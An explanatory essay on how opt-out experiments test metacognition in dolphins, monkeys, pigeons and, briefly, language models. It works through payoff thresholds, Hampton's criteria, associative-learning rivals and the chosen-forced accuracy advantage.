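# Testing whether a system knows what it knows: forced trials, new stimuli and the timing of the opt-out

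## What an opt-out test measures, and how it can be passed without self-monitoring

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she skips an exam question because the answer won't come to mind, then returns to it at the end. Psychologists can ask people how sure they are, but animals can't tell them, so researchers let animals decline a test instead. The first such experiment, with a bottlenosed dolphin, was published in 1995. Researchers have since given similar choices to pigeons, rats and several species of monkey, and more recently to language models (the programs behind chatbots), which may answer a question or reply "I don't know".

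An animal that refuses hard tests and takes easy ones may know what it knows, or it may have learned something much simpler. If tests with a certain tone have gone badly in the past, the animal can learn to avoid that tone as it would a bitter berry. This is contingency learning, in which an animal learns from rewards which response works for which cue, without consulting its own knowledge. The two can produce identical behavior, and most of the skill in these experiments goes into telling them apart.

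### The basic experiment

The subject first learns a primary task, such as a question, a discrimination or a memory test, whose answers the experimenter can score as right or wrong. It might have to press one paddle for a high tone and another for a low one, or pick out from four pictures the one it saw a minute ago. The experimenter makes some trials harder than others, for instance by moving the tones closer together or lengthening the delay. A right answer earns a large reward. An error earns nothing or brings a penalty, often a time-out in which the subject has to wait.

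The experimenter then adds an extra button. Pressing it is the opt-out response, which cancels the primary task for that trial and brings a smaller but certain reward, or an easier trial. (Papers also call it the decline, escape or uncertainty response, and abstention when the subject is a language model.) On forced trials the experimenter withholds the button, which shows how the subject performs when it can't opt out. People get interested when a subject presses the button more often as the trials get harder.

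Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe an opt-out test with rats. The rat heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and had to press one lever for "short" and another for "long". It got six food pellets for pressing the correct lever, none for pressing the wrong one, and three for declining the test.

### When opting out pays

Write R for the reward for a right answer, L for the loss on an error, r for the sure payment and p for the subject's chance of being right. Taking the test brings R with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pR − (1 − p)L. Opting out is worth r. The test is the better bet when

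pR − (1 − p)L > r,

and collecting the terms in p gives

**p > (r + L) / (R + L).**

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this kind of rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 as an optimal reject rule.

Take a subject with two answers to choose from and three sorts of trial, equally common. It gets 95% of the easy ones right, 70% of the middling ones and 50% of the hard ones, where it is only guessing. Suppose a right answer pays 10, an error costs nothing and opting out pays 6. The threshold is 6/10. On a hard trial the test is worth 5 on average, less than the sure 6, so the subject should opt out. On a middling trial the test is worth 7 and the subject should take it. Now change the payoffs and leave the subject's knowledge alone:

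| Right answer | Error costs | Opting out pays | Threshold | Trials to opt out of | Accuracy on tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | none | 72% |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | hard | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.80 | hard and middling | 95% |
| 10 | 90 | 6 | 0.96 | all | no tests taken |

Depending on the payoffs, a subject with the same knowledge should opt out never, always or anywhere in between. A raw opt-out rate is therefore a poor measure of self-knowledge, and comparing the rates of two species (or two language models) means little unless the payoffs match.

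Matching them is hard because it depends on how much the subject values each outcome. In the rat experiment the threshold, counted in pellets, is 3/6, or one half. There were two levers, so a rat that was guessing would be right half the time. A rat that cared only about its average number of pellets would therefore neither gain nor lose by declining the hardest noises. If a rat still declines them, it may simply prefer certain food to a gamble.

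Even an opt-out designed to earn an animal nothing can increase how much food it gets. In one study with monkeys, a right answer brought a pellet and an error brought a 20-second time-out, while the opt-out brought neither and moved the animal on to the next trial. Crystal and Foote simulated those rules and found that food per minute was highest for a simulated animal with some tendency to opt out. This fits the formula. With r at zero, the threshold is L/(R + L), which is above zero whenever an error carries a penalty, and 20 seconds of waiting is a penalty for a hungry monkey.

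Monkeys respond to stakes. In *Cashing out*, Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues (2014) had macaques classify stimuli of varying difficulty while their rewards piled up. An error forfeited the pile, and a "cashout" response collected it. As the pile grew, the monkeys cashed out over a wider range of stimuli, as they should have. In a simple model where a right answer adds one reward to a pile of n and an error loses the whole pile, cashing out is better when the chance of being right is below n/(n + 1), which is one half with one reward at risk and four fifths with four. Zakrzewski and colleagues rightly count this flexibility against the view that the animals respond by rigid conditioning, but it doesn't show how the monkeys gauged their chance of being right.

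The same arithmetic applies to exams and to tests of language models. Most of the standard benchmarks for these models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so the threshold is zero and guessing is always the best policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes stating a threshold t in the prompt and scoring a right answer as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and a mistake as −t/(1 − t). With those values, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 at 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale on which, at a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. It also cautions that such a rule supplies an incentive but can't ensure that the model knows its own chance of success.

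The incentive does not always work, either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), language models kept answering hard questions even when the penalty for a mistake was far larger than the reward for a right answer. Moon found the opposite failure in small open models. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the stakes had almost no effect on how often the models abstained.

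Even a subject that follows the formula perfectly might not be monitoring itself, because the formula doesn't specify how the subject arrives at p. Suppose that on the middling trials in the worked case, at the payoffs that put the threshold at 0.60, the subject remembers the answer 40% of the time and guesses on the rest, which gives the 70% accuracy. It could learn this average for middling trials and take the test every time, earning 7 a trial. A subject that could tell remembering from guessing would take the test when it remembered and opt out otherwise. It would earn 7.6 a trial and be right on every middling test it took. Both subjects opt out more on hard trials than on easy ones, so that pattern can't be used to tell them apart.

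### What counts as metacognition, and whose information it uses

The psychologist Robert Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, set out four requirements for a laboratory demonstration of metacognition:

1. There must be a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as answering exam questions.
2. Performance on it must vary. If a student gets everything right, there is nothing for her skipping to line up with.
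3. There must be a secondary behaviour, also observable, from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or control. Skipping a question is one; spending longer on a difficult chapter is another.
4. The experimenter must measure whether the two go together. Did she skip the questions she would have got wrong?

Hampton adds that the last check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for example by teaching it the answers to some questions and not others.

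This definition is deliberately broad. It doesn't require awareness or any particular mechanism, and Hampton says explicitly that several kinds of mechanism could satisfy all four criteria. He sorts them by asking who else could have made the same judgement.

Suppose a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To answer, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. Now suppose a friend asks whether you, a psychologist, could answer a question about psychology from his six-year-old. You'd say yes without searching your memory, because of your training and what you know about six-year-olds. Your friend could have predicted your success about as well as you did.

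The friend's question depends on public cues, such as the stimulus, the delay or a visible hesitation. These give information about difficulty that an outside observer could use as well as the subject can. The question about Skinner depends on a private signal, which is information about the subject's own memory or certainty that only the subject has. Both judgements are metacognition by the broad definition. The difference hardly matters to a teacher who only wants her students to spend their study time well, but it matters a good deal for the claim that an animal has access to its own mind.

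### Four explanations of a positive result

Hampton's critics and colleagues tried to remove reward from these tests. His reply, *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacogntion*, argued that this was unlikely to work, because reward is the only way to instruct an animal without language, and an animal that gains nothing by opting out has no reason to do it. He thought it more useful to find out which stimuli control the opt-out response. His longer paper had already named three circumstances that could produce the response without any private signal, and a fourth explanation that requires one. A pub quiz in which players may pass illustrates all four.

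**Environmental cues.** An animal can opt out in response to a cue that has accompanied errors in the past, without checking its memory. A quiz player does the same if he passes on every sports question because his team has lost points on them before. A teammate with the score sheet could make that decision for him. In the laboratory, the cue might be a tone in the difficult range, two images that look alike or a long delay before the memory test. It might also be something the experimenter didn't plan, such as a noise in the corridor or an itch. Either can distract an animal and lower its accuracy on that trial, and the animal can then use it as a signal to opt out.

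**Behavioural cues.** Another player has noticed that when he starts with a long "um" he usually gets the answer wrong, so after a long "um" he passes. Here the cue is the subject's own behaviour. Monkeys often look back and forth between the options before choosing, and animals are commonly slower on trials they go on to get wrong. Hampton reads this hesitation as simply the result of having no answer ready, which doesn't require the animal to know that it is unsure. The animal can then learn to opt out after a long delay, using the same information an observer with a stopwatch would have.

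**Response competition.** A third player blurts out whatever comes to him first, which is the answer if he knows it and "pass" if he doesn't. He has learned nothing about hard questions and hasn't noticed his own hesitation. A subject like this opts out more on hard trials only because no answer is strong enough to come out before the opt-out response. Hampton's animal example is a rat that knows where the food is in a maze. It runs straight there and so explores little, but nobody would say it had decided that exploring was unnecessary.

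Crystal and Foote emphasize this possibility, drawing on simulations by J. David Smith and colleagues. In the simulations, past rewards give the opt-out response a fixed, modest strength, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. The correct answer is stronger than the opt-out on easy trials, but both answers are weaker than it on hard trials, so the animal opts out. It therefore avoids difficult tests in a way that looks sensible, even though the strength of its opt-out response never changes.

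**Introspection.** The last player tries to recall the name, finds nothing and passes. A private signal controls this response, either a feeling of uncertainty or the weakness of a memory. Hampton allows that the signal could come from a full attempt to recall the memory, or could simply indicate that a memory is present without giving access to its contents.

### Which control addresses which explanation

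To rule out environmental cues, the experimenter runs a transfer test, which introduces new stimuli or conditions and checks whether the subject opts out correctly straight away. To rule out behavioural cues, the experimenter offers the opt-out before the test items appear, when the subject has nothing to hesitate over yet. To rule out response competition, the experimenter separates the two choices in time by offering the opt-out either before the test or after the answer. Introspection has no control of its own, so the case for it rests on results that the other three explanations can't account for.

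These controls can't replace one another. Offering an opt-out or wager after the answer removes the competition between answering and opting out, but the subject already knows how long the trial took and can still use its hesitation as a cue. Offering the opt-out before the test removes both the competition and the hesitation, but the subject can still use the length of the delay.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe a further check on response competition, which is to offer a better prize. This should strengthen the urge to answer at once. Researchers tried it on apes and macaques in a related task, where food lies in one of several opaque tubes and the animal may bend down and look before choosing. Response competition predicts that the animals will look less when the food is better. They did not, and in one study apes looked more. Subias and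 colleagues are still cautious, since an ape may just enjoy looking at good food. The check suits the tube task better than the ordinary opt-out test, because when the reward for opting out is fixed, a bigger prize lowers the threshold in the payoff formula, so even a subject that monitored itself perfectly would opt out less.

Hampton infers introspection by ruling out other explanations because it is hard to show directly in animals. People's reports are part of the evidence for introspection in humans, but animals make no reports, and experimenters can't observe a private signal. They can remove a tone, or a chance to hesitate, and see whether the behaviour survives, but they can't directly show that the animal used a feeling of not knowing. Hampton sorted seven experiments or groups of experiments by these four explanations. Introspection was possible in all seven, but at least one public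 explanation was also possible in six. The exception was his own 2001 study of monkeys' memory, and even there he inferred introspection only tentatively.

An argument by exclusion depends on considering all the plausible alternatives. Hampton expected his list to be incomplete, and a few years later he co-authored *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (Basile, Schroeder and colleagues, 2014), which examined a longer one. He became more confident as the evidence grew, and in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) he wrote that some of what monkeys do in these tests appears to rest on introspection.

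Other researchers doubt that exclusion can get that far, even with a complete list. Crystal and Foote point out that a fading memory is already an inner state. If a weak memory makes the animal opt out directly, just as a strong one makes it choose the right picture, the animal is using its memory without necessarily knowing anything about it. Subias and colleagues trace a similar distinction, between being in a state and knowing that one is in it, to the psychologist Josef Perner. Someone with a dry mouth can reach for a glass of water without thinking "I am thirsty". An opt-out test shows only the animal's behaviour, so ruling out one more public cue won't settle whether the animal knows about its own memory.

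People also rely on public cues when they judge their own knowledge, and the cues sometimes mislead them. Ferrigno et al. (2019) report that monkeys' confidence judgements, like those of humans, depend at least partly on conspicuous features of the stimuli. In an earlier experiment that Hampton describes, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images, though contrast did not affect their accuracy. Subias and colleagues therefore question whether researchers should automatically rule out metacognition whenever an animal relies on a public cue, a standard that would also exclude a fair amount of human metacognition.

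## A dolphin's third paddle, and monkeys denied immediate feedback

The 1995 experiment tested the bottlenosed dolphin's hearing. The dolphin heard a repeating tone and chose between two paddles. One was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz, and the other for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. The difference from 2,100 Hz ranged from nearly ten semitones, which is easy to hear, to less than a hundredth of a semitone. The dolphin got food for a right answer and a time-out for an error.

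Once the dolphin had learned this, the experimenters added a third paddle as the opt-out. Pressing it replaced the trial with an easy one, a 1,200 Hz tone. The dolphin seldom pressed it for low tones and pressed it more often as the pitch approached 2,100 Hz. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, a review from the research group behind the experiment, put the peak of the opt-outs 14 Hz below the 2,100 Hz standard, about an eighth of a semitone. Near that pitch the dolphin chose between the other two paddles no better than chance, so it opted out most at about the point where it could no longer tell the tone from the standard.

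When the tone was easy, the dolphin swam at the paddles so fast that its bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. It slowed down and wavered when the tone was hard, and its hesitation varied with pitch much as its opt-outs did. The psychologist Edward Tolman had suggested in 1927 that such wavering might give behaviourists a definition of animal consciousness.

### How rewards alone could produce the dolphin's curve

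Smith and colleagues accept that contingency learning could explain this, because the dolphin had mostly received time-outs when it answered after the hard tones, while pressing the third paddle brought an easy trial.

To see how this would work, imagine a dolphin with no sense of uncertainty at all, only a running score, V, for how well answering has gone after each tone. Count food as an outcome of 1 and a time-out as 0. After each answer the score moves part of the way towards the outcome:

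**new V = V + α(outcome − V)**

The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves the score. With α at 0.1, a score of 0.80 rises to 0.82 after food and falls to 0.72 after a time-out. Over many trials, the score fluctuates around the fraction of answers that earned food. Rules of this form are standard in theories of reinforcement learning.

At 1,200 Hz the dolphin is nearly always right, so its score for answering settles close to 1. At 2,086 Hz it is right about half the time, and the score settles near 0.5. Pressing the third paddle leads to an easy tone and then food, a little later than a right answer would have, so we can assume opting out is worth 0.7. A dolphin that chooses the option with the higher score will answer the low tones and opt out close to 2,100 Hz. The change will be gradual, because the dolphin doesn't hear a pitch the same way each time and because what it learns about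 one tone spreads to similar ones. At 2,100 Hz its usual answer is correct, which raises the score again, so the opt-outs should peak slightly below 2,100 Hz, as the real dolphin's did.

Some critics say simply that animals opt out because it gets them to the next reward sooner. Smith and colleagues reply that this is true only of an animal that already opts out selectively. In many of these experiments, an animal that opted out of every trial would never eat, and one that opted out of easy trials would only delay its food. Opting out can save time only if the animal has some way of picking out the hard trials. This is a fair reply, but a score attached to each tone is one way of doing that.

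Hesitation and response competition also remain possible explanations, because the dolphin had already wavered by the time it reached the paddles, and all three were available together. Hampton proposed testing the reward-history explanation by moving the whole task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the standard and the lower tones running from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. Even immediate success would not rule out hesitation, because the dolphin would presumably waver in the new range too.

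Experiments with monkeys made difficulty depend less on the particular stimulus. In 1997 Smith's group had rhesus monkeys judge whether two boxes of lit pixels were equally dense. The experimenters mixed pairs at several overall densities, so the monkeys couldn't tell from the density of one box whether a trial was hard. The monkeys still opted out most at the border between "same" and "different", and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people. In a 2006 experiment, two rhesus monkeys judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number that the experimenters never showed. The central number ranged from three to seven across sessions, so an array of four dots could be hard in one session and easy in another. The monkeys opted out most for arrays near the current central number, although opting out brought them only the next randomly chosen trial.

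No fixed history with "four dots" could produce that result. But the cues are still public, since anyone can see that two boxes differ only slightly in density or that four is close to five. A monkey that finds out after each answer whether it was right could learn that it tends to be wrong in those cases.

### Feedback by the block

So the next fix was to withhold that information. In 2006 Smith, Redford and colleagues, in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, had two monkeys classify boxes of pixels as sparse or dense, or opt out. The monkeys got no feedback until the end of each block of trials, when they received all the rewards they had earned and then served all their time-outs. Each block was four trials long, according to Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*.

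Suppose a monkey gets an easy sparse box right, gets a hard box wrong, opts out of the third trial and gets an easy dense box right. It gets no feedback until the block ends, when it receives two rewards and then one time-out. The time-out comes right after food and some time after the mistake, and nothing shows the monkey which answer caused it.

One of the two monkeys still opted out mainly around the border between sparse and dense, as people did in the same task. The other did not, so the positive result comes from a single animal. The experimenters then gave the successful monkey new sparse-dense tasks, with densities it had not worked with before, and it kept opting out in the same way. This was a stricter check, because a monkey that has had immediate feedback on hard trials could learn which ones to avoid and keep avoiding them after the feedback changes. In the new tasks, this monkey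 received only deferred feedback on hard trials, though it briefly received immediate feedback on the easiest boxes, at the two ends of the range, as it started each task.

The experimenters divided the densities into 26 bins, with "sparse" correct for bins 1 to 13 and "dense" for bins 14 to 26. The monkey switched from mostly answering "sparse" to mostly answering "dense" at around bin 9, so it called many boxes dense that it should have called sparse. It opted out equally often at bins 6 and 13, even though it was right 95% of the time when it attempted bin 6 and only 24% of the time when it attempted bin 13.

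If the monkey had opted out wherever answering had gone badly, it should have avoided bin 13 far more. Across all the bins, Smith and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how often the monkey declined and how often it was right. Distance from bin 9, the monkey's own border, did predict its opt-outs. They conclude that the monkey was responding to how it had divided up the task rather than to the rewards, and they call this the first separation of its kind in the field.

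The finding is good evidence against a simple tally of rewards for each density, but it only partly supports self-monitoring. Hampton's fourth requirement for metacognition was that the subject should skip the questions it would have got wrong. This monkey was wrong three times out of four at bin 13, yet it skipped those boxes no more often than the ones it nearly always got right. It resembles a student who has learned the wrong definition of a word, and so hesitates over cases that are borderline by her definition and is confidently wrong about many others. Her doubts reflect her thinking, but they are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

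Couchman and colleagues extended the method in 2010 by moving monkeys between different tasks under deferred feedback, for instance from judging density to judging the length of a line or the shape of an ellipse. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. An aversion to boxes of a certain density would not help with ellipses, so the researchers argued that low-level associative learning could not explain the result and that the monkeys must be monitoring their decisions.

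### An answer for the middle

A sceptic could still say that a monkey treats the opt-out as a third answer, meaning "medium" rather than "uncertain". The monkey would simply have learned to choose "sparse" for low densities, "dense" for high ones and the opt-out for those in between.

Smith's group tested this with six capuchins, New World monkeys only distantly related to the macaques in the other experiments. The experimenters alternated two versions of the sparse-dense task. In one, a third response let the monkeys decline the trial. In the other, the third response meant "middle" and could earn a reward when the density was intermediate. The capuchins learned the "middle" response easily and used it accurately, but they hardly used the opt-out.

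Perhaps the capuchins were already earning enough rewards that opting out wasn't worth the trouble. In a second experiment the researchers removed the easiest boxes, which lowered the overall rate of reward, and lengthened the time-out after an error more than fourfold, to 90 seconds. A correct trial lasted about three seconds, so the researchers calculated that one mistake could take up the time of 30 trials. If each of those trials would have earned a reward, the payoff formula gives a threshold of 30/31, meaning the monkey should opt out unless it is about 97% sure. In practice a capuchin would not have won all 30, so the true threshold was lower, but it was certainly high. Five of the six monkeys still almost never used the opt-out.

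This comparison shows that the capuchins could see intermediate densities and use a third response, so neither explains their trouble with opting out. Smith and colleagues argue that if opting out were just another conditioned response to middling stimuli, the capuchins would have learned it as readily as they learned "middle". They conclude that opting out depends on a different psychological signal, which capuchins barely monitor.

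That step is less secure, because the two responses also had different consequences. A correct "middle" response could bring food, while opting out only avoided a time-out, and an animal may find it much harder to learn from the absence of a penalty. Although the second experiment matched the general pace and reward structure of the tasks, this difference between the responses remained. The researchers could have given the capuchins food for opting out, but Smith and colleagues have good reason to dislike that arrangement, because food makes the opt-out attractive whatever the animal knows.

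The sixth capuchin did begin to opt out in the second experiment. Smith and colleagues suspect that after so much switching between the two tasks, it had learned to treat the opt-out and the "middle" response as interchangeable. If so, it learned to opt out sensibly in the same way that sceptics suspect macaques do.

Smith and colleagues also argue more generally that the opt-out can't always be a middle response. An animal could learn a separate response to orange, which lies between red and yellow. But when a listener is trying to detect a barely audible sound, there is no third event between sound and silence, so they say a third response must be a way of dealing with the failure to decide. They place the dolphin in a similar position, since it could scarcely tell the two tones apart. Yet it opted out more often at 14 Hz below the standard than at the standard. What it heard must have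 differed on average between those tones, and it could have learned to respond to that difference.

### Le Pelley's model and the dispute about it

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, reported that a simple associative computer model of reinforcement learning could account for the key findings of Couchman and colleagues, and for several other results that researchers had cited as problems for such models. His work challenged the strongest claim in this line of research, that deferred feedback had ruled out associative learning.

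Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, describe the central assumption. The simulated animal keeps a register for each combination of stimulus and response, and updates it over trials so that it comes to reflect past rewards. The animal's strategy then follows from the registers. In textbook models of this type the update is the rule used above for the dolphin, with a separate score for each response (Le Pelley's own equation may differ in detail):

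**new V(s, a) = V(s, a) + α[outcome − V(s, a)]**

Here s is the stimulus, such as a box in bin 6, and a is the response, which may be "sparse", "dense" or the opt-out. Nothing in the rule represents confidence or uncertainty.

A rule like this seems to need an outcome for every response, which the experimenters withheld. There are at least two ways around the problem, and they do not work equally well.

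Feedback for a whole block still carries some information about the trials in it. If the subject from the payoff table (95%, 70% and 50% right on easy, middling and hard trials) answered every trial in blocks of four, it would earn an average of 3.10 rewards in the block around a given easy trial and 2.65 in the block around a given hard one. An animal that credited each trial with a quarter of its block's rewards would value easy stimuli at about 0.78 and hard ones at about 0.66, compared with 0.95 and 0.50 under immediate feedback. Deferring the feedback cuts the gap to a quarter, and a real monkey might never detect such a small difference, but Smith and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the monkeys had no way to connect rewards with particular stimuli.

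Still, the successful monkey in the 2006 experiment can't have been sharing out the rewards by block. It was wrong so often at bin 13 that this method would have given that bin a lower score than bin 6. The monkey should then have opted out more often at bin 13 than at bin 6, but it did not.

The second way around the problem is generalization, the spread of learning from one stimulus to others like it. When this monkey entered a new task, it had immediate feedback on the easiest boxes. Rewards at the sparse end would strengthen the response "sparse", and some of that strength would spread to denser boxes, weakening towards the middle. The strength of the response "dense" would spread inwards from the other end in the same way. Somewhere between the ends both responses are weak, so an opt-out of modest strength can be the strongest response there, even without feedback on any hard trial.

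This could also explain the puzzling bins. If the habit of answering "dense" is somewhat stronger than the habit of answering "sparse", the two will be equally weak at a point on the sparse side of the correct border, and the monkey will switch answers there. Its opt-outs will gather around the same point, even though its worst errors lie further along. The monkey did roughly this, switching at bin 9 and opting out at similar rates on either side. So the result rules out a model in which each density has only its own record of rewards, but not one in which response strengths spread from the ends of the range. Smith and colleagues went too far in describing the result as contrary to all associative interpretations.

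To explain generalization, a modeller also has to say where the opt-out's strength came from, because the opt-out earned no food in these tasks. The strength may have come from avoiding time-outs during earlier training. A general readiness to press that button isn't tied to any one stimulus, so it could carry over from density to lines and ellipses. But if a modeller can choose the strength freely for each task, the model will fit a wide range of results without having predicted any of them.

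Both sides returned to the argument in 2014, and the 2015 paper examined what a fitted model can prove. Smith and colleagues fitted an associative model to about 3,000 trials from a macaque called Murph, who had classified boxes at 60 densities with immediate feedback and an opt-out that only brought up the next trial. The model was like the group's earlier simulations and gave the opt-out a constant strength. With two adjustable numbers, it predicted the 180 response rates (three responses at 60 densities) with an average error of less than 0.02.

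They then present a rival model, in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty and places two cut-offs along the density scale. It answers "sparse" below the lower one and "dense" above the upper one, and opts out in between. Both models have two adjustable numbers, so simplicity is no reason to prefer the associative one. They complain that many of their colleagues nevertheless treat a good associative fit as settling the matter, and that editors have disallowed discussion of metacognition because of such a fit.

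The models are similar despite their names. In the associative model, the tendency to answer weakens towards the middle of the range and drops below the tendency to opt out at one density on each side. Those two densities serve as the cut-offs. The choices can therefore look the same whether a habit or a feeling of confidence changes along the scale.

Smith and colleagues are therefore right that a good fit wouldn't show that Murph is only a conditioned animal. But Le Pelley's challenge to the deferred-feedback studies doesn't depend on showing that. Couchman and colleagues had claimed that an associative explanation was impossible, and one working associative model refutes that claim, though it doesn't show that the monkeys work that way. A fairer comparison would fit both models to a monkey's choices in one task, keep the fitted values fixed, and see which model better predicts its choices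 in the next task.

The field has moved towards Smith's side of the argument without quite accepting his conclusion. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the primate results, while researchers still disagree about whether the processes involved should be called metacognition. Beran (2019), a member of Smith's group and a co-author of the deferred-feedback studies, wrote that accepting some animals as metacognitive still faced important empirical and theoretical challenges, as it had ten years earlier.

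Hesitation is one of the explanations that deferred feedback does not rule out. Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey*, found that a rhesus monkey's opt-outs in sparse-dense tasks went with long delays and wavering, much like the dolphin's. A monkey that had learned to opt out after wavering could apply that rule in any new task, with or without feedback, because it would waver there too. It would probably waver most where its two answers were evenly balanced, which for the monkey in the 2006 experiment was around bin 9. Response competition also predicts more opting out there. In all of these tasks, the monkey could see the box when it chose whether to opt out, and the opt-out was offered at the same time as the two answers.

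## Forced trials mixed in at random: pigeons matching samples and monkeys judging motion

The experiments with the dolphin and the pixel boxes relied mainly on which trials the animals opted out of. In 1999 Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth, who worked with pigeons at the University of Toronto, argued that researchers should also check whether opting out improves an animal's score. If a pigeon opts out when it has forgotten, it will mostly remember the answers to the tests it does take, so it should score better on those than on tests it can't avoid. If it opts out for reasons unrelated to its memory, it should score the same on both.

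This comparison requires both forced trials and free trials, on which the animal may opt out. The chosen-forced advantage is accuracy on the free trials where the animal took the test, minus accuracy on the forced trials. Crystal and Foote describe how this advantage and more frequent opting out on harder trials together became the field's standard for metacognition.

### What the advantage measures

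Suppose a subject takes a memory test of 100 trials, each with four pictures to choose from. It remembers the answer on 60 trials and gets all 60 right. It has forgotten the answer on the other 40, so it guesses and gets 10 right. If every trial is forced, its accuracy is 70%.

Now suppose it opts out of 30 trials. If it picks them at random, it gives up, on average, 18 trials it remembers and 12 it has forgotten. It is then right on 49 of the remaining 70, which is still 70%. If all 30 are trials it has forgotten, it keeps the 60 it remembers and guesses on only 10. It then gets 62.5 out of 70 right on average, or about 89%, so the chosen-forced advantage is 19 percentage points.

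More generally, let p be the subject's chance of being right on a trial if it takes the test, and o its chance of opting out. Over all the trials,

**free accuracy − forced accuracy = −cov(o, p) / (1 − mean of o)**

where cov(o, p) is the covariance, which is negative when the subject opts out more on trials it would probably get wrong. The covariance is zero for random opting out, and so is the advantage. This is close to Hampton's fourth requirement, that the student should skip the questions she would have got wrong. The formula also gives a reason for care in comparing animals. The denominator shrinks as the subject opts out more often, so two subjects with the same covariance can have different advantages.

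### How a long delay can produce the same advantage

Suppose the delay is short on half the trials and long on the other half. The subject remembers 90% of the answers after a short delay and 30% after a long one. With guesses included, it gets 92.5% right after short delays and 47.5% after long ones, so its overall forced accuracy is again 70%.

If this subject opts out after every long delay and never after a short one, it takes only short-delay tests and gets 92.5% of them right, an advantage of 22.5 points. That is more than the subject in the first example gained by tracking its own memory, even though this subject only has to judge roughly how long the delay was.

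The advantage disappears if the experimenter looks only at short delays, where accuracy is 92.5% on both free and forced trials. After long delays the subject never takes a free test, so the experimenter has no free trials to compare with the forced ones. The covariance in the formula has two parts, one from differences between the delays and one from differences among trials with the same delay. A subject can produce the first part by responding to the delay. To produce the second, it must respond to something that varies among trials with the same delay, such as the state of its memory.

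Experimenters must therefore compare forced and free trials at equal difficulty. Inman and Shettleworth predicted that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate with and without the opt-out, but the clock-watching subject, which has no metacognition, is more accurate with the opt-out when the experimenter pools the delays. Some models with no self-monitoring show this advantage even at equal difficulty, so the prediction can still be challenged there.

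The usual standard also expects the advantage to grow as the task gets harder. That holds only up to a point. Take a subject that opts out of three quarters of the trials it has forgotten and none that it remembers:

| Trials remembered | Accuracy on forced tests | Accuracy on tests chosen | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 98.0% | 5.5 |
| 60% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 19.3 |
| 30% | 47.5% | 72.4% | 24.9 |
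| 10% | 32.5% | 48.1% | 15.6 |
| 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |

In the bottom row the subject has forgotten everything, so it guesses on both chosen and forced tests, even though it may know that it has forgotten. Equal accuracy on chosen and forced tests is therefore weak evidence against self-monitoring on the hardest trials, where the opt-out rate is more informative.

### Why the forced trials must come at random

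Mixing forced and free trials at random gives both kinds, on average, the same items and the same mix of delays, and spreads the animal's hunger and tiredness evenly between them. If an experimenter instead ran the forced trials in the morning and the free trials in the afternoon, the animal might be hungrier in one session and better practised in the other, and either difference could look like a chosen-forced advantage.

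The animal also must not know in advance whether it will be able to opt out. If it knew it could, it might not bother to look at the sample. If it knew it had to take the test, it might look harder, which would raise forced accuracy and hide a real advantage on the tests it chooses to take. It might also give up on forced trials because it dislikes them, which would lower forced accuracy and create a false advantage. Experimenters avoid these problems by waiting until the animal has seen the material it needs before showing whether it can opt out.

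Even then, an animal can ignore the sample on some trials and hope to be offered the opt-out. Suppose it does this on 30% of trials, guesses between four pictures on those and gets 85% of the others right. If it opts out whenever it has ignored the sample and has the choice, it will be right on 85% of the tests it chooses to take and 67% of the forced ones. This advantage would remain if the trials compared were equally difficult, though the animal only needs to register that it wasn't looking.

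Removing the opt-out might itself lower accuracy. An animal that was about to press the button may get flustered or answer carelessly when the button is missing. Mixing the trials at random can't fix this, because the button is still missing on every forced trial.

Some arithmetic can catch the worst cases. Forced trials should contain the same mixture as free trials, including those the animal would have declined. If F is forced accuracy, A is accuracy on the free tests it took, and d is the share of free trials it declined, then its accuracy on the declined trials should have been

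**[F − (1 − d)A] / d.**

In the first example this is (0.70 − 0.7 × 0.893)/0.3, or 25%, which is what guessing among four pictures should give. If forced accuracy had been 60% and nothing else had changed, the result would have been about −8%. Accuracy can't be negative, so something about the forced trials must have made the subject do worse. Disruptions can also go undetected. If a subject opts out of 30% of trials at random and the missing button cuts its forced accuracy from 70% to 60%, the formula gives a believable 37%. Training animals on forced trials beforehand helps because they are then used to the opt-out being missing.

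### Pigeons with the opt-out beside the test and before it

*Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019) describes Inman and Shettleworth's procedure. The pigeon pecked a sample and, after a delay, had to pick it out from three stimuli. It got six food pellets for a right answer and a time-out for an error. On some trials it could opt out for three pellets, either before the three stimuli appeared or while they were displayed.

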